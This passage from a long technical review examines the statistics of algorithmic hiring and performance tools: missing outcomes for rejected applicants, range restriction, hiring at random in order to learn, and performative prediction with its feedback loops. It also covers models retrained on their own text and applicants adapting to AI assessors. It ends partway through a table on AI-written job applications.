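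*Decision Traces* (Shafiq, 2026), a study by a vendor of hiring software, illustrates the second problem. It analysed 10,765 agents at an insurance company and found that 28.0% of those with insurance experience reached a sales milestone, compared with 33.7% of those without. It concluded that screening for experience would have excluded many productive agents. But everyone in the data had been hired. If managers hired people without experience only when they interviewed very well, these hires would be better than inexperienced applicants in general, and the comparison would be a poor guide to how the rest would have sold.

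Differences between decision-makers can partly make up for missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method uses them to compare a model with human decision-makers. Suppose two screeners each receive 100 applicants at random, and the lenient one interviews 30 while the strict one interviews 10. The evaluator removes the 20 people the model scores lowest from the lenient screener's 30, then compares the outcomes of the remaining 10 with those of the strict screener's 10. This works even if the screeners notice things that the data omit, but it provides no outcomes for the 70 people whom even the lenient screener rejected. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the nearly random assignment of New York bail judges to correct for missing outcomes, which made their predictions more accurate. An employer that replaces its screeners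 with one tool loses the variation that these methods need.

### Range restriction

Personnel psychologists call a version of this problem range restriction. They measure a selection test's validity by the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. If a firm hires only high scorers, the hires' scores are close together, and the correlation is weaker among them than it would be among all applicants.

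For example, suppose a test score has a correlation of 0.50 with performance among all 1,000 applicants, and the firm hires the top 100. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation among the hires will be only about 0.23. The standard correction is

$$r_c=\frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1+r^2\left(1/u^2-1\right)}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among the hires, and $u$ is the standard deviation of their scores divided by that of the applicants' scores. In the example $u$ is about 0.41, and the formula turns 0.23 back into 0.50. It assumes that the firm selected people on the score itself, and that the straight-line relationship among the hires, with the same scatter around it, continues through the 900 people the firm rejected. A firm that follows its tool closely will therefore see records in which the tool appears to predict poorly, and might drop a useful tool.

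Employers often select on something other than the test, though. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees, whom the firm may have hired years earlier based on an interview. The restriction is then indirect, and its size depends on how closely test scores and interview results are related. Concurrent studies often don't report how the firm chose its employees, so meta-analyses, which combine many studies, used typical values of $u$ from studies that had followed applicants.

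Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that this practice had inflated the estimates. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* reports their view that $u$ tends to be 0.90 or higher when restriction is indirect. With $u$ at 0.90, correction raises an observed correlation of 0.23 only to 0.25. Sackett and colleagues concluded that selection procedures remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Their revision also changed the ranking of methods. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, reports that structured interviews may now be the strongest predictor.

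*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the reasoning about concurrent studies, and *To correct or not to correct* cites evidence against the 0.90 figure. Both sides accept the correction when researchers know how widely the applicants' scores varied, which gives vendors a reason to keep the scores of rejected applicants. A vendor that trains on current staff is much like a researcher running a concurrent study, and needs to know how the employer chose those staff.

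### Hiring people in order to learn

Exploration means selecting some people the model would reject in order to observe their outcomes. Suppose the example firm sets aside 10 of its 100 places each year for people drawn at random from group B's applicants. After five years it will have 50 new B records, and it can expect 25 of them to be successes. Adding the original 8 successes in 20 records gives an expected 33 in 70, or 47%.

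The estimate is still below 50% because the file still includes the unlucky early sample. The result also depends on chance, and in about two cases out of three the pooled rate will still be under 50% after five years. A tool that simply ranks the groups would therefore probably keep placing A first. The firm also has to account for the uncertainty in each rate.

Group B would make up 70 of 700 records after the five years, the same 10% as at the start. A check on group proportions would show no improvement, although the evidence about B is much better. The reweighted file, in which the estimate is still 40%, would pass the same check.

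The draw must be random. If managers picked the ten, they might choose the people whose careers looked most like group A's, and the firm would learn little about the others. The method also assumes that the people drawn get the same training and support as other hires, and that ability in group B does not change much over the five years.

Exploration can also target the people about whom the model is least certain. Li and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026) tested this on 88,666 applications to one firm for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs. The firm rejected about 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, and about 90% of interviews led to no hire. The researchers trained their models on the interviewed applicants from 2016 and 2017 and applied them to the 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating the models after every 100 applicants. The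 label was whether an interviewed applicant was hired.

One model, a standard supervised one, ranked people by their predicted chance of being hired. The other used an upper confidence bound:

$$s(x)=\hat{E}[y\mid x]+\alpha B(x)$$

The first term is the same kind of prediction, and $B(x)$ is a bonus that is larger for people whose features are unusual in the training data. The researchers set $\alpha$ at 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval. Under a simplified version of this rule, the example firm would immediately start hiring from group B first. Group B's 40% rate is based on only 20 records, so its upper bound is about 61%, compared with about 57% for group A's 50% rate, which is based on 180 records. After 100 more hires from B, half of them good, both upper bounds would be about 57%.

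| How the firm picks interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |
| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | Slightly lower than with them |
| Supervised model with a quota | Close to their share of applicants | About 10% (estimated) |

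The estimates are necessary because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models picked. The researchers weighted the results of similar people who were interviewed, which assumes that recruiters saw nothing relevant beyond the data. They had reason to believe this because recruiters worked from nearly the same standardised information as the models and never met the applicants, and because the people whom strict screeners chose did no better than those whom lenient screeners chose.

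The researchers also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they happened to draw a lenient screener. Among them, 8.5% of those with high exploration scores were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. The difference is in the same direction as the main result, but it is small relative to the statistical error.

The study also has limits as evidence about exploration. Its models could not learn from anyone the recruiters had turned away. The label reflects the firm's own hiring decisions, which may be biased, and only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings. Neither model visibly learned during the 16 months. The clearest evidence of learning comes from a simulation in which the researchers made the quality of Black applicants rise over time. The exploring model detected the change sooner than the supervised one, which rarely selected Black applicants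 and so gained little new data about them.

### The cost and fairness of exploring

An employer may object to hiring people its tool would reject, but in the example it would lose few good employees by doing so. If group B really had a 40% success rate, ten random hires from B would include four good employees, compared with five from A, so the firm would lose one good employee a year. If the rates are equal, it loses none. The loss is larger when the tool is good at picking individuals. If 70% of the applicants it ranked highest did well, replacing ten of them with random hires who had a 50% success rate would lose the firm two good employees a year.

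Hiring one bad surgeon or pilot could be far more serious, so an employer would have to limit the draw to people who meet the safety requirements. It could also explore earlier, with interviews or trial tasks, as the models of Li and colleagues did. This is cheaper, but an interview shows whether the firm likes a candidate and is weaker evidence of how the person would perform.

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) treats exploration as an investment, weighing any immediate loss from a decision against its value for later ones. In the simplest case, where the decision-maker ignores individual features, the best policy is to accept people readily at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. A firm that hires a few people a year for a job it will soon abolish has little reason to explore. A vendor that serves hundreds of employers has much more reason, although each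 employer would bear the cost of its own hires.

The fairness objection is harder to answer with arithmetic. A lottery place for someone in group B displaces someone in A with a higher score. This is less troubling when the higher score rests on 20 old records, and even with ten reserved places, an applicant from A would have an 18% chance of a job while an applicant from B would have a 2% chance. A person hired as an experiment may also give up another job and then fail, a harm employers can reduce by giving that person the same support as other hires.

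Existing procedures also involve luck. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, and applicants could not choose who read their résumé. An announced lottery for a few places is arguably fairer, since every eligible applicant has the same chance and the results can help later applicants.

Reserving places for a group may still be unlawful if the group closely tracks sex or ethnic origin. Li and colleagues note that quotas often face legal challenges, and they see it as an advantage that their method reserves no places by group. The example firm could instead draw its ten people at random from everyone the tool rejected. If the tool fills the other 90 places from A, the rejected pool contains 410 people from A and 500 from B, so five or six of the ten would come from B each year. After five years the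 expected estimate for B would be about 46%, only slightly behind the reserved scheme. The random hires could also supply evidence for an audit. But a draw from the applicants cannot include people who have stopped applying.

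## Predictions that change what they predict

Even if the example firm filled every gap in its records by hiring some people at random and reviewing everyone fairly, its tool could still change the outcomes in those records. This is clearest in performance evaluation, because a firm that reviews all its staff each year sees an outcome for everyone the tool has scored.

Say the firm has a second tool that predicts each employee's chance of a good review next year. Managers give training and the better assignments to people with high scores, which makes a good review more likely, so the prediction is one of the causes of the outcome.

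Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern called economic forecasting impossible in 1928 because people would react to any authoritative forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. On a plot of the outcome against the forecast, both between 0 and 1, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

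### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. Ordinary theory assumes that examples come from one fixed distribution. Training then looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The paper replaces the fixed distribution with a distribution map, written $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$. For each model $\theta$ that the firm could deploy, the map gives the distribution of features and outcomes that would result.

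The natural measure of a model is its loss on the data it brings about itself. This is its deployed risk, which the paper calls performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $z$ is one person's features and outcome, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The model appears twice on the right-hand side because changing it changes both the predictions and the people they are about.

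A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower deployed risk. A stable model does at least as well as any other on the data the firm now has, but another model might do better on the data its own deployment would produce. If deployment doesn't affect the data, both definitions describe the same model.

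Write $G(\theta)$ for the model that best fits the data $\theta$ has produced. Repeated retraining deploys that model, collects its data, and starts again:

$$\theta_{t+1}=G(\theta_t)$$

A stable model is one that this process leaves unchanged.

### A score that brings training

A simplified version of the performance tool gives everyone in a group the same score $\theta$, between 0 and 1. The chance of a good review is $0.3+0.5\theta$, so it rises from 30% at a score of 0, when nobody gets any help, to 80% at a score of 1, when everybody gets all the help available. The loss is the squared error $(y-\theta)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a good review and 0 otherwise. On any set of records, the score with the lowest average loss is the share of people who got a good review.

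Before the firm had the tool, 30% succeeded, so the vendor's first score is 0.3. That score leads to some training for workers, and 45% succeed the next year. The vendor retrains the model and gets 0.45, which leads to more training for workers, and the following score is 0.525. The scores approach 0.6, where retraining no longer changes the score because $0.3+0.5\times0.6=0.6$. Until then, each score is too low for the year in which the firm uses it. A drift detector would correctly flag a change in the workforce each time.

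### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining must end at a stable model. It uses three constants.

| Constant | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$, sensitivity | How far the data can move when the model changes by one unit | 0.5 |
| $\beta$, smoothness | How much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit | 2 |
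| $\gamma$, strong convexity | How sharply, at the least, the loss curves upwards around its minimum | 2 |

The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one into the other if they were heaps of soil. When the only outcomes are success and failure, it is the difference between the success rates. A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if the distance between $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ is always at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta'$. In the example, raising the score by 0.1 raises the success rate by 0.05, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The other two constants come from the slope of the squared error, $2(\theta-y)$, which changes by 2 when either $y$ or $\theta$ changes by 1.

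The theorem says that if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point:

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert$$

Repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how sharply the loss rises away from the best fit. In the example $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so each retraining halves the score's distance from 0.6. After five retrainings the score is within 0.01 of 0.6.

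The proof compares two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. At the retrained model $G(\theta')$, the average slope of the loss on the data of $\theta'$ is zero, because this is the minimum. (A minimum at the edge of the permitted range needs slightly more care.) Now swap in the data of $\theta$. They differ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, so the slope at $G(\theta')$ moves away from zero by at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. Since the loss curves by at least $\gamma$, a point with a small slope must be close to the minimum, which for these data is $G(\theta)$. This gives

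$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

If the fraction is below 1, each retraining brings any two models closer together. Repeated retraining therefore converges to the only model that retraining leaves unchanged, by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

### When it does not settle

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, if the loss is linear, the best fit can jump from one end of the permitted range to the other each time the model is retrained, however weakly the data respond to its predictions.

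A strong response to predictions can also keep retraining from settling. Suppose a tool predicts resignations and the firm gives raises in proportion to the predicted risk $\theta$, so that the chance of leaving is $1-\theta$. The sensitivity is then exactly 1, which is too high for retraining to converge. A first score of 0.8 brings large raises, and 20% of employees leave. The retrained score of 0.2 brings small raises, and 80% leave, which returns the score to 0.8. A score of 0.5 would be stable, but retraining from 0.8 never reaches it.

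There may also be no stable score, meaning one that equals the resignation rate it produces. Suppose the firm gives raises only to employees with a score above 0.5, and everyone with a raise stays while everyone without one leaves. If everyone's score is 1, nobody resigns, so the next score is 0. Everyone then resigns, so the next score is 1 again.

The theorem covers the worst case, and retraining can settle even when its conditions are not met. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate borrowers who changed some of their details in response to the lender's model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the borrowers reacted weakly and never settled when they reacted strongly. A variant that takes one small training step per deployment also settled for weak reactions, although none of the settings met the theoretical condition for it.

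### Why the more accurate score is less calibrated

Scores are calibrated if each one equals the success rate of the people who receive it, so that 60% of people who score 0.6 succeed. If people who receive a score $\theta$ succeed with probability $p$, the average squared error is $p(1-p)+(p-\theta)^2$. The first term is the error that remains even when $\theta=p$, and the second is the penalty for miscalibration.

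| Score | Success rate | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In this example the error is $0.3-0.1\theta$, so it falls steadily as the score rises, and the performatively optimal score is 1. That score is 20 points too high, since only 80% succeed. But it leads to so much training that success becomes more predictable, which reduces the error by 0.08, while the 20-point miss adds only 0.04.

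Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce deployed risk: learning, which fits the present data better, and steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. The stable score of 0.6 is the best that learning can do. The score of 1 has a lower deployed risk, and the improvement comes entirely from steering.

The firm could not see this in its own records. If the vendor tested a score of 1 on data produced under 0.6, it would measure an error of 0.40 and reject the new score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Even if the vendor deployed a score of 1, successive retrainings would lower it to 0.8, then 0.7, and eventually back to 0.6.

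Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit. In the example, $L_z$ is 1, so the gap can be at most 0.5, and it is actually 0.4. If the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ were 0.05, the gap could be at most 0.05, so a firm whose scores hardly affect anyone can ignore the difference.

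An optimal model is not necessarily good for the staff, either. Suppose the work is harder and the chance of success is $0.1+0.5\theta$. The error is then $0.1+0.3\theta$, which is lowest at a score of 0. The most accurate tool predicts that everyone will fail, so nobody gets training and 90% do fail. The stable score, 0.2, is less accurate, but twice as many people succeed.

### Two identical groups with different stable scores

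So far the help has grown in proportion to the score. Managers may instead prefer to set a cut-off and train everyone at or above it. Suppose there are two groups of staff, and in both, people who score below 0.5 have a 0.2 chance of success and people who score 0.5 or more have a 0.8 chance.

The first group starts with a score of 0.2. It gets no training, 20% succeed, and retraining the model returns 0.2. The second group starts with 0.8, gets the training, and 80% succeed. The vendor could retrain the model every year without changing either score.

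The different starting points could come from chance. In the firm's old hiring records, 50% of group A and 40% of group B had done well, although the groups were equally able. If the vendor uses those rates as its first scores for staff, A just qualifies for training and B just misses it. After one retraining the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so a chance difference in a sample of 20 has become a real difference of 60 points in performance.

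Most routine checks would find nothing wrong. The scores are calibrated in each group, and the squared error is 0.16 in both. The data contain each group in the right proportion, with accurate reviews. The tool even appears to have become good at predicting success. A common measure of ranking, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. If the groups are the same size, it was 0.5 when they performed alike, no better than a coin toss, and it is now 0.8 because the tool's scores made their performance differ.

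The theorem does not rule this out, because its conditions do not hold. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by 0.02, but the success rates they produce differ by 0.6, which is 30 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as scores on either side of the cut-off get closer to it, so no value of $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

There can be two stable scores even if the success rate never jumps suddenly. With squared error and one score per group, a stable score equals the success rate it produces, so the sensitivity must be at least 1 somewhere between two stable scores. Suppose success rises in a straight line from 0.2 at a score of 0.4 to 0.8 at a score of 0.6, a slope of 3, and is flat outside that range. If each new score is set to the last success rate, a group that starts at 0.51 moves to 0.53, 0.59, 0.77 and then 0.8, while one that starts at 0.49 moves to 0.47, 0.41, 0.23 and then 0.2.

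### What the match between data and population is worth

When a vendor trains a stable model on data from the model's own deployment, the training data match the deployed population in features, outcomes and the relationship between them, as long as the population keeps responding in the same way. If "sufficiently representative" in Article 10 means representative of the people on whom the employer uses the tool, training this way is close to ideal compliance.

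The data match the population equally well at 0.2 and at 0.8. Representativeness depends only on this match, not on whether the population is good or fair. Perfectly representative data can therefore contain historical bias, which in this case the tool itself created.

Correcting the situation would even make the data look worse for a time. If the vendor raised the first group's score from 0.2 to 0.8, the only representative data available at the time would show a 20% success rate and so support the old score. A year later, 80% of the group would succeed and the new score would be calibrated.

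### When only the outcomes respond

The distribution map allows a tool to change any part of the data, including who applies and how they describe themselves. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies a narrower case, in which a decision can change a person's outcome but not their features. A fixed function $p^*(x,\hat{y})$ gives the chance of success for a person with features $x$ who receives decision $\hat{y}$. This suits a performance tool that draws on past records, since a score given today cannot alter last year's sales, but not a hiring tool whose applicants reword their résumés for it. The model also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on the decisions about others, which fails if ten people compete for three training places.

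In this setting, it is more useful for a firm to estimate an employee's chance of success both with and without the training than to estimate a single chance of success. Kim and Perdomo prove that a single predictor of this kind can support many goals. For example, squared error rewards accurate forecasts, while a loss of $1-y$ rewards only success. In the harder job above, a score of 0 is best under the first loss and a score of 1 is best under the second. To learn such a predictor, their method needs records of decisions made at random, which a firm that always follows its tool does not have.

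Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, examines the value of calibration in the same setting. He proves that a learner that may randomise can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even if outcomes jump as the prediction changes. The predictions can be calibrated both overall and within each of many specified groups. He also proves that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, predictions calibrated in a suitable sense are stable. Calibration therefore gives the same match between data and population, with the same limits.

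His last result is an extreme case. Suppose the chance of success is 0.01 above the score for scores up to 0.5 and 0.01 below it for higher scores. A tool that gives everyone a score of almost exactly 0.5 is calibrated and has an error of 0.25, the worst possible here. A tool that gives everyone a score of 0, or everyone a score of 1, has an error of 0.01. The construction is artificial, but it proves that calibration does not guarantee a low deployed risk.

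*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a more realistic case from medicine. A hypothetical hospital used to give radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To reduce overtreatment, it now reserves the therapy for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited from it. Without it they die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slow-growing tumours, so the model ranks patients by survival at least as well as before.

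The same paper proves that, in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone alike, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing. The performance tool is consistent with this result. Success was 30% before the firm used any score and is 60% at the stable score, so no single score can be calibrated both times. If an employer finds its tool as well calibrated as on the day of purchase, the tool may be having no effect on anyone.

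### The 2026 results on online algorithms

In practice, the original theorem gives no guarantee to a firm that uses a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the limit on how strongly the data may respond. Its result concerns online algorithms, which update a model as data arrive. An online algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Fitting each new model to all the data collected so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex.

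The firm could keep every model that the algorithm has produced and draw one at random for each employee. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. The approximation improves the longer the algorithm runs. They assume a bounded loss, an algorithm that makes no random choices of its own, and a fresh observation from each deployed model, but nothing about how people respond. In the resignation example with a cut-off, scores fitted to all past data settle near 0.5 instead of alternating between 0 and 1.

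Because of the random draw, two employees with identical records can get different scores, which an employer would find hard to explain to the one with the lower score. But Farina and Perdomo report that finding one stable model is computationally intractable in general once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is clearly above 1, even if such a model exists.

A mixture may also take too long to find. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the older restrictions "patently false in practice" and work out how many deployments are needed without them. For a model with $d$ parameters and an error tolerance $\delta$, about $d\log(1/\delta)$ deployments are enough, and in the worst case nearly that many are necessary. With 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, that is roughly 90 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. An online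 platform might manage that in a few years, but an employer that waits a year for each set of reviews would need roughly 90 years.

Neither result helps the two groups in the step example. Their scores of 0.2 and 0.8 are already stable, and these algorithms are designed to find stable scores.

### Language models that learn from their own text

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more hopeful about strong feedback. He assumes that the average outcome is a multiple of the prediction plus a fixed part, the stable signal, which does not depend on the model. In the performance example, the signal is 0.3 and the multiple is 0.5. Retraining with a penalty on large predictions converges even if the multiple is above 1. The resulting predictions are too large or too small, but they are proportional to the signal, so they still rank people correctly.

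This ranking holds only if the feedback is equally strong for everyone. Suppose both groups have a signal of 0.3, but mentors give more time to group A, so the multiple is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. Without the penalty, A's stable score is $0.3/(1-0.5)=0.6$ and B's is $0.3/(1-0.2)=0.375$. Both groups satisfy the original theorem and each has only one stable score, but the scores differ. Hardt's analysis covers such cases and gives the same formula.

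He applies the idea to language models, which predict the next word or word fragment and increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote. Let $P^*$ be the probabilities in human text, $P_t$ those of the current model, and $\lambda$ the share of new training text that the current model wrote. Then

$$P_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)P^*+\lambda P_t$$

and the difference from human text shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ each round. With 90% model-written text, about a third of the original difference remains after ten rounds and less than 1% after 44.

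If the developer instead keeps all the old text in a growing pool, as many do, the difference shrinks roughly as $t^{-r}$, where $r$ is the share of human text in what the developer adds each round. If that share is 10%, halving the difference takes on the order of a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If nobody adds any human text, the model does not change.

These calculations assume that each model fits its training data perfectly, that human text doesn't change, and that every kind of context stays in the data. People's use of language models to write may weaken the second assumption. For a selection tool, the equivalent of human text would be outcomes that no earlier version of the tool had influenced. An employer that uses a tool for every decision may have no such outcomes.

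### How well the framework fits one employer

The framework assumes that the vendor sees a fair sample of everyone in $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, including their outcomes. That is reasonable for reviews of existing staff, but it fails in hiring because the vendor sees outcomes only for the people hired (the selective labels problem). One could define the distribution map to cover only hires, but a stable model's data would then match the hires rather than the applicants.

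The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. Staff keep what they learned in earlier years, so real data change more slowly. Suppose half of each year's success rate carries over from the year before and half responds to the current score. The scores then rise from 0.3 to 0.375 and then 0.431, rather than to 0.45 and 0.525. They still approach 0.6, but a firm that checks after two years might conclude that its tool has little effect.

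The assumption of a smooth response is doubtful when a firm uses cut-offs. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. Students just below it graduate much more often than those just above. The step example exaggerates the problem, because a whole group shares one score and crosses the cut-off together. If scores vary from person to person, a small change in the model moves only the people near the cut-off. The combined response is then steep but continuous, and its steepness depends on how many people are near the cut-off.

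The theorem also assumes that the vendor sees the whole distribution at each retraining, but in practice the vendor has only a sample. A firm with 100 reviews a year measures a success rate of about 50% with a standard error of 5 points, so its score would fluctuate around 0.6 without settling. Hardt shows that if the response is linear, two successive retrainings are enough to calculate the exact strength of the feedback, which here is $(0.525-0.45)/(0.45-0.3)=0.5$. At this firm, the second step of 0.075 would be about as large as the standard error of the difference, 0.07. Measuring the response properly requires deliberately varying the scores.

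The condition on the loss function is the easiest to meet. Squared and logistic loss become strongly convex if the vendor adds a penalty on large parameters, at least for simple models. A large neural network does not meet the condition.

Finally, employers share applicants and staff with one another. In work that Farina and Perdomo summarise, retraining by several firms at once converges if the squares of their individual ratios $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ add up to less than 1. If each firm's ratio is 0.5, as in the example, three firms meet the condition and four do not. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies the same problem for agents that all retrain at the same moment, and shows that a joint equilibrium exists if a single matrix meets a certain condition. The agents' data depend on all of their models, so one employer's records could keep shifting because of tools it has never seen.

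## Evidence that applicants and workers adapt to the tools

How far an employer's records shift depends on how strongly people react to the tools, which the theory does not predict. Most measurements concern how applicants present themselves. Fewer concern how a tool changes workers' performance, and there is very little evidence on what happens when a firm retrains a tool on the resulting data.

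### How people describe themselves to a machine

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, comparing people who believed an AI would assess them with people who expected a human assessor. In one study, 513 participants imagined applying to a college and rated from 1 to 7 how analytically they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI averaged 6.00 and those who expected a human averaged 5.59, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations. Those who expected an AI also said they would rely less on intuition (4.20, against 4.82 for a human assessor).

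People seem to describe themselves differently to an AI assessor because they believe AI rewards analytical people. In a later experiment, some participants first had to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. They then described themselves much as people did for a human assessor.

The effect was smaller when the answers had real consequences. The researchers asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four of them analytical, by how well they described them, and told them truthfully that the ranking would decide who joined a paid research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes can add up to anything from 10, if all four come first, to 26, if all four come last. The median sum was 16 when an algorithm assessed the rankings and 18 when a person did. On the freelancing site Upwork, 278 people applied for one of two event-planning jobs that were identical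 except for the assessor. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 4.41 on the analytical scale, compared with 4.02 for the others, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment in the Upwork study.

Another study included people who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. They averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people describing themselves to a human assessor and 5.85 for those describing themselves to an AI. This matters for vendors that train on a client's current staff, as pymetrics did. If employees with nothing at stake answer like the unassessed group, the training data will differ from the applicants' data from the start, even if the two groups are equally analytical.

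Goergen and colleagues also calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, then 27% of participants would pass if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. Part of that 27% is probably ordinary variation, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

These experiments are good evidence that people adapt to a tool before it scores them. They did not measure participants' later job performance, so the claim that the changed answers predict performance less well is an inference.

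### Gaming and real improvement

The theory of such reactions is called strategic classification. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, traces it to a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, which treats the problem as a game. The employer announces a rule $f$. An applicant whose real features are $x$ then reports the features $\hat{x}$ that give the highest value of

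$$u(x,\hat{x};f)=\mathrm{val}(\hat{x};f)-\mathrm{cost}(x,\hat{x})$$

The first term is what the applicant gains from the rule's decision, and the second is the cost of changing $x$ into $\hat{x}$. The employer tries to choose the rule that works best after applicants have responded to it.

Suppose the example firm interviews everyone who scores at least 60. An interview is worth ten hours of effort to an applicant, and each extra point takes one hour of polishing. Everyone with an honest score from 50 to 59 will polish up to 60, so the firm can no longer tell a 50 from a 60. If it expects this, it can raise the cut-off to 70, which only people with an honest score of at least 60 will try to reach. It then selects the people it wanted, although those at 60 have each spent ten hours polishing.

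This correction fails when one group needs more time than another to raise its scores. If group B needs two hours to gain a point, perhaps because fewer of its members pay for a writing tool, only those with an honest score of 65 or more will reach 70. The firm loses everyone in B between 60 and 65. The records also become less informative because applicants with different honest scores now have the same recorded score.

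Podimata notes that most of this theory assumes applicants know the rule, although in practice they seldom know it fully. The participants in Goergen and colleagues' experiments were guessing at the rule. An applicant for a counselling job who plays down intuition may even lower their own chances, which a model of perfectly informed applicants would not predict.

Some changes in features are real improvements, like the career changer's serious course. Podimata calls a feature causal if changing it also changes the person's true outcome, and a proxy if it does not. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants with a certificate would do well in the job, compared with 30% of those without it. Then 100 people without the certificate obtain it. If the course teaches them the job, 60 of them will do well too, and the success rate among holders stays at 60%. If they buy the certificate without learning anything,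 only 30 will do well, and the rate among all 200 holders falls to 45%.

If applicants really improve, the old training data have the wrong proportion of certificate holders but are still right about what a certificate indicates about an applicant. If applicants game the tool instead, the data are wrong about both. Retraining would then make a certificate count for less for everyone, including the 100 people who earned it. The old records cannot show in advance which will happen, because a 60% success rate among holders is equally consistent with a useful course and with a certificate that only able people used to bother to get.

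### What AI writing did to applications

The best evidence of a feature losing its meaning comes from written applications. Economists call an application a signal if it takes effort to produce and able people find that effort easier. Employers can then learn something about applicants from the effort they made. Language models make that effort almost unnecessary.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a platform for short-term remote work. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job advertisement, from 0 to 18, and compared the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The tailoring scores for the later period come from jobs posted after March 2024.

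| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
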